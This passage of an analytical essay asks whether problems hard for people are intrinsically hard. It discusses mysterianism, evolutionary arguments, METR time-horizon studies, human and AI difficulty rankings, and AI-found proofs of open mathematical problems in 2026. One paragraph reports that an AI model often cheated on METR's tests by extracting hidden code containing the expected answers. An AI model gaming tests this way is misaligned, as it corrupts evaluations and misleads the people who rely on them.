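*Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) argues that McGinn confuses two meanings of "understand": finding a theory intuitive, and having a theory that describes the world correctly. McGinn's evidence is mostly about bewilderment, the feeling that no answer could make sense. But quantum mechanics is a very accurate theory that many physicists still find bewildering. People might likewise be able to discover the true theory of consciousness, even if it seems odd to them.

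Chomsky reads the history of physics differently. Seventeenth-century physicists thought they understood something when they could describe it as a machine whose parts push on each other. But gravity acts across empty space, which Newton himself called absurd. Scientists eventually got used to it, and Chomsky thinks they did so by giving up on an intelligible world and settling for intelligible theories. He may be right, but the loss hardly matters to the absolute-hardness argument. Engineers can send a probe to Saturn using a theory of gravity that Newton found absurd, and an Alzheimer's drug would help patients even if nobody found its mechanism intuitive.

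A further objection is that McGinn and Chomsky consider one person working without equipment. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens might have reported that humans, whose brains had evolved among slow, medium-sized objects, would never understand curved space-time. Human brains have changed little since then, yet physicists now understand it well enough to make satellite navigation work. They gained that understanding through mathematics, instruments and the work of many generations. To prove that a problem is permanently beyond humans, a pessimist would have to show that no combination of such aids, including future ones, could help solve it.

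That is a fair demand, but the absolute-hardness argument depends on an equally sweeping claim about all solvers, so it needs similar support. If future aids include AI systems, people might also "overcome" a limit by having a machine solve the problem for them. Boudry and colleagues expect human progress to get bogged down, with each advance taking more effort than the last, rather than to hit a wall. How quickly the effort grows presumably depends on the solver. One reason it grows is that each new scientist has more to learn before reaching the frontier, which would be much less of a problem for a solver with a faster and larger memory.

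Demircioğlu argues in *Against McGinn's Mysterianism* that McGinn's reasons for calling the problem unsolvable by people conflict with his claim that it has a natural solution. If nothing in space and nothing found by studying the brain could explain consciousness, it is hard to say in what sense P is an ordinary natural property.

Chomsky's general point still seems plausible to some degree. Human brains evolved, and it would be surprising if they could grasp every truth. But his point doesn't tell us which problems are closed to us. McGinn admits that a long record of failure is only suggestive, and we would expect the same record if the problem were hard for any mind or if the right idea were ten years away. McGinn (2014), in *Mysterianism Revisited*, writes that "Mysteries of nature are facts of human psychology", but nobody has a test for identifying those facts. Premise 1 therefore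 has to allow for closure as a real possibility, but that possibility is weak evidence against the premise in any particular case.

### What evolution suggests

The way in which the human mind evolved might indicate how good it is. Several arguments start from this idea, and they disagree.

One argument is that people are roughly the least intelligent species that could build a civilization. Earlier human relatives lived for millions of years without building one. Then minds like ours appeared, and cities and science followed soon afterward by evolutionary standards. If the first species intelligent enough to build a civilization started almost at once, it probably had little more intelligence than it needed, and there is no reason to expect that level to be near the maximum possible.

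The argument's weak point is its claim that civilization began "almost at once". Deutsch describes hundreds of thousands of years in which people could already think creatively but almost nothing changed, and he blames cultures that suppressed new ideas. If he is right about the dates, something other than a lack of intelligence delayed civilization, and humans may have been well above the minimum intelligence it required when it began.

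An argument for the other side is that the human brain is presumably close to the size at which the benefits of more intelligence stop outweighing the drawbacks of a larger brain. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight and uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest. It roughly tripled in size over two or three million years and then stopped growing. If a still larger brain had been an overall advantage, natural selection should have kept enlarging it.

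This may well be true of hunter-gatherers. But human intelligence would have stopped growing either because more of it brought no further benefit or because larger brains needed too much food and made births too dangerous. Only the first reason would apply to machines. A brain runs on about 20 watts, whereas a large data centre can draw more than a hundred million, and childbirth doesn't limit its size.

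Evolution also did not select the brain for its ability to do research. According to Deutsch, progress was so slow that no generation benefited from it, so the brain evolved to preserve and copy existing knowledge, not to innovate. Deutsch doesn't conclude from this that people are poor innovators. Still, if scientific ability is a by-product of selection for something else, it is very unlikely to be close to the best possible.

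Boudry and colleagues cite a related argument from the psychologist Steven Pinker, that natural selection favors economy and so would not have given people the brainpower to understand the whole universe. They also quote the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who holds that intelligent creatures can evolve only in an intelligible world. Rescher's point suggests that people can understand the parts of the world that mattered to their ancestors, such as animals, tools and other people, but it gives much less reason to expect them to understand protein chemistry.

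Together, these arguments make it unlikely that the human brain is near a general optimum for solving scientific problems. They don't show how much improving on it would help.

### Human bottlenecks

Some human limits need no theory of mind or evolution to establish them. They are ordinary bottlenecks, and they come from bodies and not from problems:

- Working memory holds only a few items. When a step in an argument depends on thirty facts at once, most of them have to go on paper, where the reader can look at only a few at a time.
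- Adults read about 240 words a minute. Someone who read for eight hours every day for fifty years would get through about two billion words. Meta trained Llama-3.1-405B on some 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, or more than five thousand times as much. (It also needed vastly more text than a child does to learn to use language, so it learned less from each word.)
- A surgeon or research mathematician typically spends more than twenty years in education and then has perhaps forty years in which to use it.
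- Nobody can copy a skilled mind. When an expert retires, the replacement has to start again from the alphabet. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies notes that physics allows minds that copy themselves and trade experiences, and a company that has trained one AI system can already run thousands of copies of it.
- People sleep for about a third of their lives.
- An adult brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and cannot grow. Engineers can add hardware to a machine.

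Organizations get around some of these limits. A thousand people can read more than one person can, and they can work in shifts. But they have to share what they find through speech or writing, and each of them still has the same small working memory. Division of labour works well when a problem splits into parts, but badly when the solution depends on noticing that a detail in one specialty matches a detail in another, and no single person knows both.

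Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence, based on speed, numbers and quality, and each would ease several of these bottlenecks. None of the three requires a machine to think thoughts that people cannot. The bottlenecks are therefore a stronger objection to premise 1 than cognitive closure is, because everyone agrees that they exist. It is still uncertain how many problems remain unsolved mainly because of them.

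### A proof that nobody can hold in mind

The classification of the finite simple groups, a theorem in mathematics, is a good test of this. These groups are the building blocks of finite symmetry, somewhat as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers. According to the theorem, each one either belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. About a hundred mathematicians proved it, mostly between the 1950s and the 1980s, in several hundred papers that fill at least ten thousand pages.

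A defender of universality can point out that a trained mathematician could understand any page of the proof classifying the finite simple groups. At an hour a page, one person could read its ten thousand pages in about five years of full-time work. But by the end, the reader would have forgotten most of the details from the beginning, and errors in a proof often lie in how distant parts fit together. Daniel Gorenstein, who had led the project, announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but a large part was still missing. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith supplied it only in 2004, with about 1,200 pages of new argument.

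The case gives little support to cognitive closure, since people invented every concept in the proof. It fits better with a point Boudry and colleagues make about the 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson, which is that probably no single scientist understands every detail of it, but the scientific community does. The community that understands the classification is small, and many of its members are old or have died. Some specialists have been writing a new version of the proof, partly so that younger mathematicians can follow it, and expect it to take about five thousand pages.

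If they succeed, perhaps half of the original length will have been due to how people found the proof rather than to the theorem itself. Nobody knows how short the shortest proof is. A mind that could keep all ten thousand pages in mind at once would be much better placed to look for it, even if it had no concepts that people lack.

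## Whether people and AI systems find the same problems hard

If a problem is hard for people because of its own properties, as premise 1 says, then a very different solver should also find it hard. Researchers can now test this because AI systems can attempt thousands of the tasks that people do.

Two solvers agree in ranking if they order problems the same way from easiest to hardest, and in level if they solve about the same share of them. A ten-year-old and an accountant would probably rank twenty sums by difficulty in much the same order, but the accountant might get all twenty right and the child only eight. If premise 1 is true, people and AI systems should agree in ranking. Premise 3, that a far more capable system would do only slightly better than people, is about level.

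### Task length and the success of AI agents

The best-known evidence that problems harder for people also tend to be harder for AI systems comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software and research tasks and gave the same tasks to AI agents, which are systems that use tools to work through many steps. They then calculated each agent's 50% time horizon, meaning how long a task takes people when the agent succeeds at it half the time.

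METR's current set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain that about four engineers typically attempt each task, and that METR averages the times of those who succeed. For 29 per cent of the tasks, METR had no valid times and used a time supplied by an expert instead. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people who attempt the tasks have about five years of relevant experience but know nothing about the particular project, so a "two-hour task" is one that takes an experienced new hire two hours.

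METR assumes that an agent's chance of success, p, depends on task length as follows:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(horizon / task length)

The slope β measures how strongly human time predicts failure. On METR's own tasks it averages about 0.6, so each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. At that slope, an agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 50 per cent of one-hour tasks, about 35 per cent of two-hour tasks and about 14 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

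Nguyen and Fithian used data on 26 AI systems to test the assumption that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which systems solved it, then compared that with how long the task takes people. The two were strongly linked overall, but between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the systems. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore a much smaller gain for an AI system than progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

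The time people need for a task is also a limited guide to whether an AI system will succeed at it. METR put the time horizon of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, at 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. People needed similar amounts of time for both groups, so something else made one group easy for GPT-5 and the other hard.

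Long tasks remained harder for AI systems than short ones, but the length of the tasks they could complete grew greatly. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data file as of October 2026, gives about 17.4 hours, roughly 260 times as long, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. The 17.4-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, because only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

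A newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, often cheated in METR's tests, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated the model's horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, but considers none of these figures robust.

### How the link varies between kinds of work

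METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the same method to nine existing tests. The best systems of the time had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, mathematics contests and programming. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to operate a computer through its screen or a web browser. For those systems, a task that takes a person a minute or two with a mouse was about as hard as a mathematics problem that takes a person an hour or two.

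The order of difficulty for AI systems may still have resembled the human one within each kind of work, but it did not across kinds. Part of the reason had little to do with the problems themselves. In one computer-use test, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75 per cent of the failures examined. Those failures don't show that the tasks were hard, since a person with a broken mouse would fail them too.

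The link between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI systems also varied in strength. It was strong for competitive programming. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it seemed strong for the older GPT-4 Turbo but weak for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini answered most questions correctly and did about as well on those that took people a long time as on those they answered quickly. On a set of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

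*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study of ordinary office work, found a weaker link. It tested 41 language models on more than 6,000 kinds of task from American occupations. Workers with experience of each job judged whether a manager would accept the result without edits. The models passed 60 per cent of the time, and their success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks that were ten times longer. With METR's slope of 0.6, the same increase in length would lower a 60 per cent success rate to about 17 per cent.

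Mertens and colleagues also estimated the link between task length and success separately for each family of jobs. In about half of the families, they found no statistically significant relation. In the others, success fell by between 3.5 and 9.7 points for each tenfold increase in length.

Some of this contrast probably comes from the method. The workers reported how long a task takes, whereas METR mostly timed people, and errors in reported times make any real relation look flatter. The tasks also differ. One bad line can stop a long program from working, while a long memo with one weak paragraph may still be acceptable.

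### Time spent thinking

A second line of research compares effort instead of success. Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they answer, and researchers can measure the length of that working in tokens. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda et al., 2025) tested whether this length predicts how long people take on the same problems.

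DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, was tested on seven kinds of reasoning task and produced more tokens on the problems that took people longer. The types of problem that took people longer also took the model more tokens. MIT News reports that arithmetic was the least demanding for both, and ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, was the most demanding. De Varda and colleagues then repeated the result with five other models.

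Davidson (2025), in *AI Reasoning Effort Predicts Human Decision Time in Content Moderation*, later found the same relation in three leading models. Both the people and the models took longer over close calls, where the cases did not differ on important variables. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) tested two models on six tasks at three effort settings, and the match with human times was about the same at each setting.

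*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) summarizes the two main doubts that critics have raised. The first is that the length of a model's written working may not measure how much thinking it does. De Varda has replied that the length can track human effort even if the working isn't a faithful record of the model's computation. The second is that a match in effort doesn't show that models and brains solve problems in the same way. But a difference in method would support the absolute-hardness argument, because if two solvers work in different ways and still need more effort on the same problems, the extra effort more likely comes from the problems.

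Very hard problems are the more troublesome exception. As the title of *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) suggests, people may give up where models keep working. Someone who gives up on a hopeless problem after a minute has a short response time, so response time stops measuring difficulty for the problems the argument is about.

### Errors on the same questions

Researchers have also compared people and models question by question. *The Shared Word* (2026) sorts Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized open model, solved about 18 per cent of the puzzles with no correct human judgments, 26 per cent of those with one, 37 per cent of those with two, and 47 per cent of those with three. The smallest models followed this pattern less closely.

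GPT-5.6 Sol, however, solved 72.5 per cent of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments had missed. The researchers went through these puzzles by hand and found no single cause for the model's advantage. It seemed better at producing and judging possible answers. With only three human judgments per puzzle, other people might well have solved some of the 43. But the result illustrates how two solvers can find roughly the same puzzles harder even though one solves most of those the other misses.

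*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found only moderate agreement between people and language models in the difficulty ranking of spelling puzzles. People easily found words such as "data" and "papa", but the models missed them more than 92 per cent of the time. About 83 per cent of people found "loll", which the models missed 98 per cent of the time. The models certainly knew these words, but probably missed them because language models take in text as chunks of several letters and so have trouble with individual ones. The models' rankings correlated better with one another, at about 0.46 on average, than any model's did with the human ranking.

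Language models are also bad at predicting what people find hard. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) asked models to estimate how difficult exam questions would be for students. Larger models did not reliably do better. The models' estimates tended to agree with each other but not with the students' actual results, and the models could not suppress their own knowledge well enough to imitate a struggling student.

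### Moravec's paradox

The most famous example of people and computers finding different problems hard is much older than language models. In the late 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec and other computer scientists noted that computers could do well on intelligence tests but struggled with perception and movement that small children manage easily. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) gives the example of chess and Go, where computers beat the world champions but needed a person to move the pieces for them.

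The usual explanation is evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to make them very good at both without conscious effort. People have done written arithmetic for only a few thousand years. If this is right, climbing stairs may be intrinsically harder than long division, but it feels easy because we inherit most of the solution.

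AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* calls that explanation highly dubious and argues that such reasoning has encouraged both alarm about superintelligent reasoning and false comfort about robots. The paradox's examples also aren't a representative sample, because nobody names a paradox after tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as adding two and two, or hard for both, such as predicting next year's share prices. So although the mismatches are real, they don't show how common mismatches are.

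The paradox still partly held in 2026. In March, Quanta Magazine (2026) asked researchers behind Atlas and Digit, two leading humanoid robots, whether their machines could handle any stairs or doorway. One answered "Not reliably" and the other did not think the problem was totally solved. A month earlier, according to Understanding AI, robots from the Chinese company Unitree performed a martial arts routine alongside human dancers on television. So even among movement tasks, the order of difficulty is different for robots and people, since most people can climb stairs but few can perform martial arts on stage.

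But the gap is narrowing quickly. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96 per cent success rate. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent in November 2026, against 27.6 per cent for its predecessor. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* adds that the newer model outperformed most systems built specifically to control robots.

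Premise 1 of the absolute-hardness argument is about problems that are hard for people, so robots' difficulty with stairs doesn't count against it. Chess and long multiplication do count against it, because they are hard for people but easy for computers. A defender of the argument needs some reason to think that curing a disease is not another exception.

### Puzzles that people can solve and machines could not

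Some researchers have deliberately looked for cases where people and AI systems differ in which problems they find harder. The ARC-AGI tests, which François Chollet began in 2019, consist of unfamiliar puzzles that need almost no background knowledge. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97 and 98 per cent on a private set from the first version. For the second version, the designers kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved.

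The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. R&D World gives the best score among leading models from early 2026 as 0.5 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the standard conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own system for managing the model's memory. In a run with that system, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels.

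The difference between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent came from memory. Under the standard conditions, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, while OpenAI's system also preserved its earlier reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent is therefore 62.7. Limited memory had also lowered the older model's score. OpenAI found that letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and compress long histories raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

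Calling the games easy for people also needs some qualification. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that only two of twelve testers finished every level of one game. The designers made sure that some people could solve each game, but people's results differed widely.

ARC Prize stresses that these games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and doesn't regard Astra's result as proof of human-level general intelligence. But AI systems went from almost total failure to a nearly perfect score in less than a year, on the same puzzles. The puzzles were therefore hard for machines in early 2026 because of those machines' limitations. Some problems that are hard for people now could likewise be hard because of human limitations.

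### Other explanations for agreement

When the same problems are hard for people and language models, the problems themselves are one possible reason, and the models' training data is another. Language models learn from human writing, which contains countless worked solutions to easy problems and few or none to the hardest, so a model could find a problem hard because people seldom solved it. Calculators and early chess programs did not learn from human text, and which problems were easy or hard for them differed greatly from what is easy or hard for people. This may support the training-data explanation, but those machines were also much narrower than language models, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter.

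People and AI systems may also find the same tasks hard simply because the tasks are long. Suppose a task has n steps, one mistake ruins the result, and the solver does each step correctly 99 per cent of the time. The chance of success is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90 per cent for 10 steps and 37 per cent for 100. Even if every step is trivial, two solvers that have nothing in common except occasional slips will both do worse on longer tasks.

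Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests that METR's results may largely be explained by agents running a constant risk of failure for each minute that a person would need. If the risk were exactly constant, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time would be about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. In Metavert's figures for recent models, it is only a quarter to a tenth. Constant risk also can't explain why GPT-5 always solved some two-hour tasks and never solved others. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern more generally. If human time and the agent's ability alone determined the chance of success, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. METR's results probably reflect both accumulated slips and differences in kind between tasks.

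To the extent that slips explain the agreement, it is little evidence about solvers' level of ability. A solver that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time has a 90 per cent chance of finishing 100 steps and a 37 per cent chance of finishing 1,000. It ranks tasks by length in the same order as a 99 per cent solver, but can handle tasks ten times as long. A small improvement per step therefore greatly increases what a solver can finish, which is the opposite of what premise 3 predicts.

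The choice of problems limits the evidence further. METR can time a task only if somebody finishes it, and it uses tasks that a computer can score. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that much real work can't be scored this way, because goals shift and people disagree about whether the result is any good. The ARC-AGI designers kept only puzzles that people had solved. These tests therefore compare solvers on problems within human reach, while premise 1 is about problems beyond it. METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, whereas many open problems have occupied specialists for decades. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why longer tasks should follow the same trend.

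## What solved open problems show

Open problems in mathematics test premise 1 more directly, because nobody has solved them. They are also subject to a selection effect, because a problem counts as open only if everyone who tried it failed. Decades of failure can't show whether a problem is hard for any solver or whether its solution requires an approach people don't usually take.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about a new kind of solver. Suppose every problem has one difficulty for people and another for the new solver, both measured in standard deviations from the average, with a correlation of r between them. If both follow bell curves, problems that are 3 standard deviations harder than average for people will be, on average, 3r standard deviations harder than average for the new solver. When r is 0.9, that is 2.7, nearly as far above average as for people. When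 r is 0.3, it is only 0.9, so a new solver that is no better than people overall will be able to solve many of these problems, but it should also fail at many that people can solve.

If most open problems are hard for any solver, a new solver should solve very few of them, and each should take enormous effort. If most are open because people tend not to try the approaches that would work, a new solver should soon solve a fair share of them, and some of the solutions should be short or take little effort to find.

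Some problems may also have stayed open because nobody had the time to solve them. Only a handful of specialists have ever worked on most published open problems, and a new solver could settle many of these with ordinary work. Famous problems are better evidence because generations of very good mathematicians have tried to solve them.

A solver that was better than people at everything would also solve open problems, even if it found the same problems hard that people do. The absolute-hardness argument would still fail, because premise 3 is that such a solver would gain little.

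### One attempt each at 4,000 problems

Announcements of AI solutions usually leave out the failures. When OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems in early August 2026, Willison (2026) pointed out on his blog that the company hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent money on without success. The company's next large release included that number.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The manuscripts form 372 families, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that one family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative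 proofs. Most results came from a fixed procedure and used about as much computing as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model mostly worked from a single prompt telling it to solve the problem fully, even if the problem was open.

Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a success rate of about 9 per cent. The figure is rough because some families contain progress instead of a full solution, and the company left out results it thought minor. It also depends on which 4,000 problems the company chose. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that the company also withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Computer-checkable proofs accompanied about 42 per cent of the main results.

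Even a rate of 5 per cent would refute the view that nearly all open problems are out of reach. But more than nine-tenths of the set remained unsolved, and a defender of the absolute-hardness argument can say that those are the hard ones. However, the model put so little effort into each problem that more attempts might solve more of them. Ten attempts would solve about 61 per cent of the problems if each had an independent 9 per cent chance of being solved at every attempt, but still only 9 per cent if the model always solved the same ones. The true figure is presumably in between, and finding it would require repeated attempts.

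Neglect can't explain all the successes. According to a Proof of Atlas count cited by Mowshowitz, the release settled 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, or 18 per cent. That is twice the overall rate, although a company choosing what to publish will favour famous results. One manuscript proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well any fast method can approximate the answers to certain hard problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. Another manuscript settled Barnette's conjecture in graph theory, and Willison quotes Jake Boggan, who had spent thousands of hours on it over 24 years.

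The Riemann zeta function takes complex numbers as inputs, and its zeros, the inputs where it equals zero, determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis states that all of these zeros, apart from some trivial ones, have a real part of exactly 1/2. Until October, nobody could rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. One of the manuscripts shocked number theorists by proving that no zero has a real part above 7/8. This was one of the few results that needed more than one prompt. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said that a person who proved it would have won an instant Fields Medal.

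FrontierMath, a set of very hard questions from the research group Epoch AI, is a useful comparison because its main questions already have answers. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier in September, up from a best score of about 5 per cent when the tier launched in July 2025. The leading systems could therefore answer almost all of these questions, which experts could answer and a computer could mark, but OpenAI's model still failed at most of the open problems OpenAI gave it. That is some evidence that open problems are harder for machines as well, and it fits a value of r well above zero and well below one.

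### The Riemann hypothesis

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, another of Mowshowitz's posts, notes that this problem differed from the others AI had solved because people had named it in advance more often than any other as a warning sign of powerful AI. Since nobody chose it after seeing which problems AI could solve, a sceptic can no longer say, as was possible until November, that the famous problems AI had solved just happened to be easy for it.

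Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI system, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independently written checkers had accepted it.

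Experts had badly misjudged how long this would take. A month earlier Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested that people and AI might manage it by 2050, and some forecasters had expected 2035, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that expert forecasters had put only a 10 per cent chance on any further Millennium problem falling by the end of the year. (The Millennium problems are seven famous ones for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each.)

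The human contribution was substantial. In his announcement, Alpöge says he had prepared for the problem since he was a student, combined two ideas from a simpler setting, and steered the work towards the right analogy. He also recognized an older argument in disguise in one of OpenAI's results. His timeline of the main steps begins on 6 October, so the final push took about six weeks. He writes that by the end Claude "far outpaced me", and admits he has little mastery of one of the central subjects, automorphic forms on higher rank groups.

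The older argument is Sergei Stepanov's, from the late 1960s, and it concerns a relative of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov needed to show that an equation has few solutions. A polynomial of degree D that isn't zero everywhere has at most D roots, counting a root m times if the polynomial vanishes there to order m. Suppose someone can build a polynomial of degree D that vanishes to order m at each of the N solutions. Then

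m × N ≤ D

so N is at most D/m, and a larger m gives a tighter bound. To vanish to a high order, a polynomial's derivatives must vanish too, and whole numbers have no derivatives. That had made the trick very hard to transfer. Alpöge and Claude imitated it with theta lifts, an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested applying about √X of these lifts in a row to deal with the primes up to X. For primes up to a million, that means a chain of about a thousand, and Alpöge expected this suggestion to make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

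It is harder to say whether the proof contains new mathematics. In March, Tao had told Dwarkesh Patel that the problem probably needed either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. Bartosz Naskręcki's map of the argument, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides it into fourteen components. All the difficulty is in one estimate, whose tools include theta lifts, Galois representations and bounds from Iwasawa theory, all of which number theorists already had. On that evidence, the proof looks more like a new connection than a new type of mathematics, though according to Understanding AI it is too long and rough for any verdict yet.

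After reading only Alpöge's notes, Brian Conrey, a leading expert on the hypothesis, told the news agency AFP that the argument looked seriously complicated and that he didn't think any person had been close to finding it. He also expected simpler ways to exist, according to NTV's *1 milyon dolarlık bilmece* (2026). Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, has a different proof in a draft of about 940 pages. It still has gaps, but if he can fill them, people were closer than Conrey thought.

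### How long a proof has to be

Even a proof with more steps than any person could take is limited evidence of absolute hardness, because a much shorter proof may exist. Five days after a 17-million-line proof appeared, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, more than 220 times shorter. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six different checkers accepted the compact proof. There is also a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines.

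Much of the original length seems to have been accidental. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge had mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that he was joking and the real number was about 60,000. He added that most of it was probably unnecessary. First proofs are often longer than they need to be. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Tao's hope that mathematicians will put more effort into giving each result "its right proof rather than its first proof".

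Nobody knows how short the proof can get. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide in ordinary mathematical language with the help of several AI systems, but it rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, a few days after the announcement, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". If the shortest proof fills thousands of pages, the Riemann hypothesis was hard for people partly because of the theorem itself. If someone shortens the proof to fifty pages, it was hard mostly because nobody had thought of the right chain of ideas.

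### Long searches and missed ideas

The effort behind the other results of 2026 varied widely. In September OpenAI announced that its model had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite at some point. Lean certified that proof too. According to Mynet's *Türk matematikçi Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann hipotezini çözdüğünü duyurdu*, about 10,000 AI agents worked together on the Navier–Stokes proof for 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, that is 880,000 hours, or about a century, of continuous work.

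A search this massive would fit absolute hardness in steps, but three hundred mathematicians working full time would put in as many hours in about a year and a half. An agent's hour isn't the same as a person's, and no one has organized three hundred mathematicians around one problem, but the total is not astronomical. The search also didn't start from nothing. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges OpenAI tackled the proof after learning that he and Alpöge were using a specific method on a related problem. OpenAI denies this. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result of their own.

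The ten results from August were far cheaper. OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000, in a statement Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. That seems to be the total for all ten, though Willison read it as the limit for each. Either way, finding each answer cost less than a mathematician's monthly salary. By the working definition of absolute hardness, then, these problems were never very hard, even counting each one's small share of the model's training cost.

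Some of the solutions were also simple. One of the ten was a group that is not "sofic", which roughly means that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate it. Mathematicians had been asking for years whether any such group exists. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the quantum computing researcher Yuen (2026) calls this one "simple, easy-to-describe". Two weeks before these August results, Alpöge had used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one polynomial map can undo another (Monash Lens, *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*). Anyone with a computer algebra program can check a counterexample of this sort.

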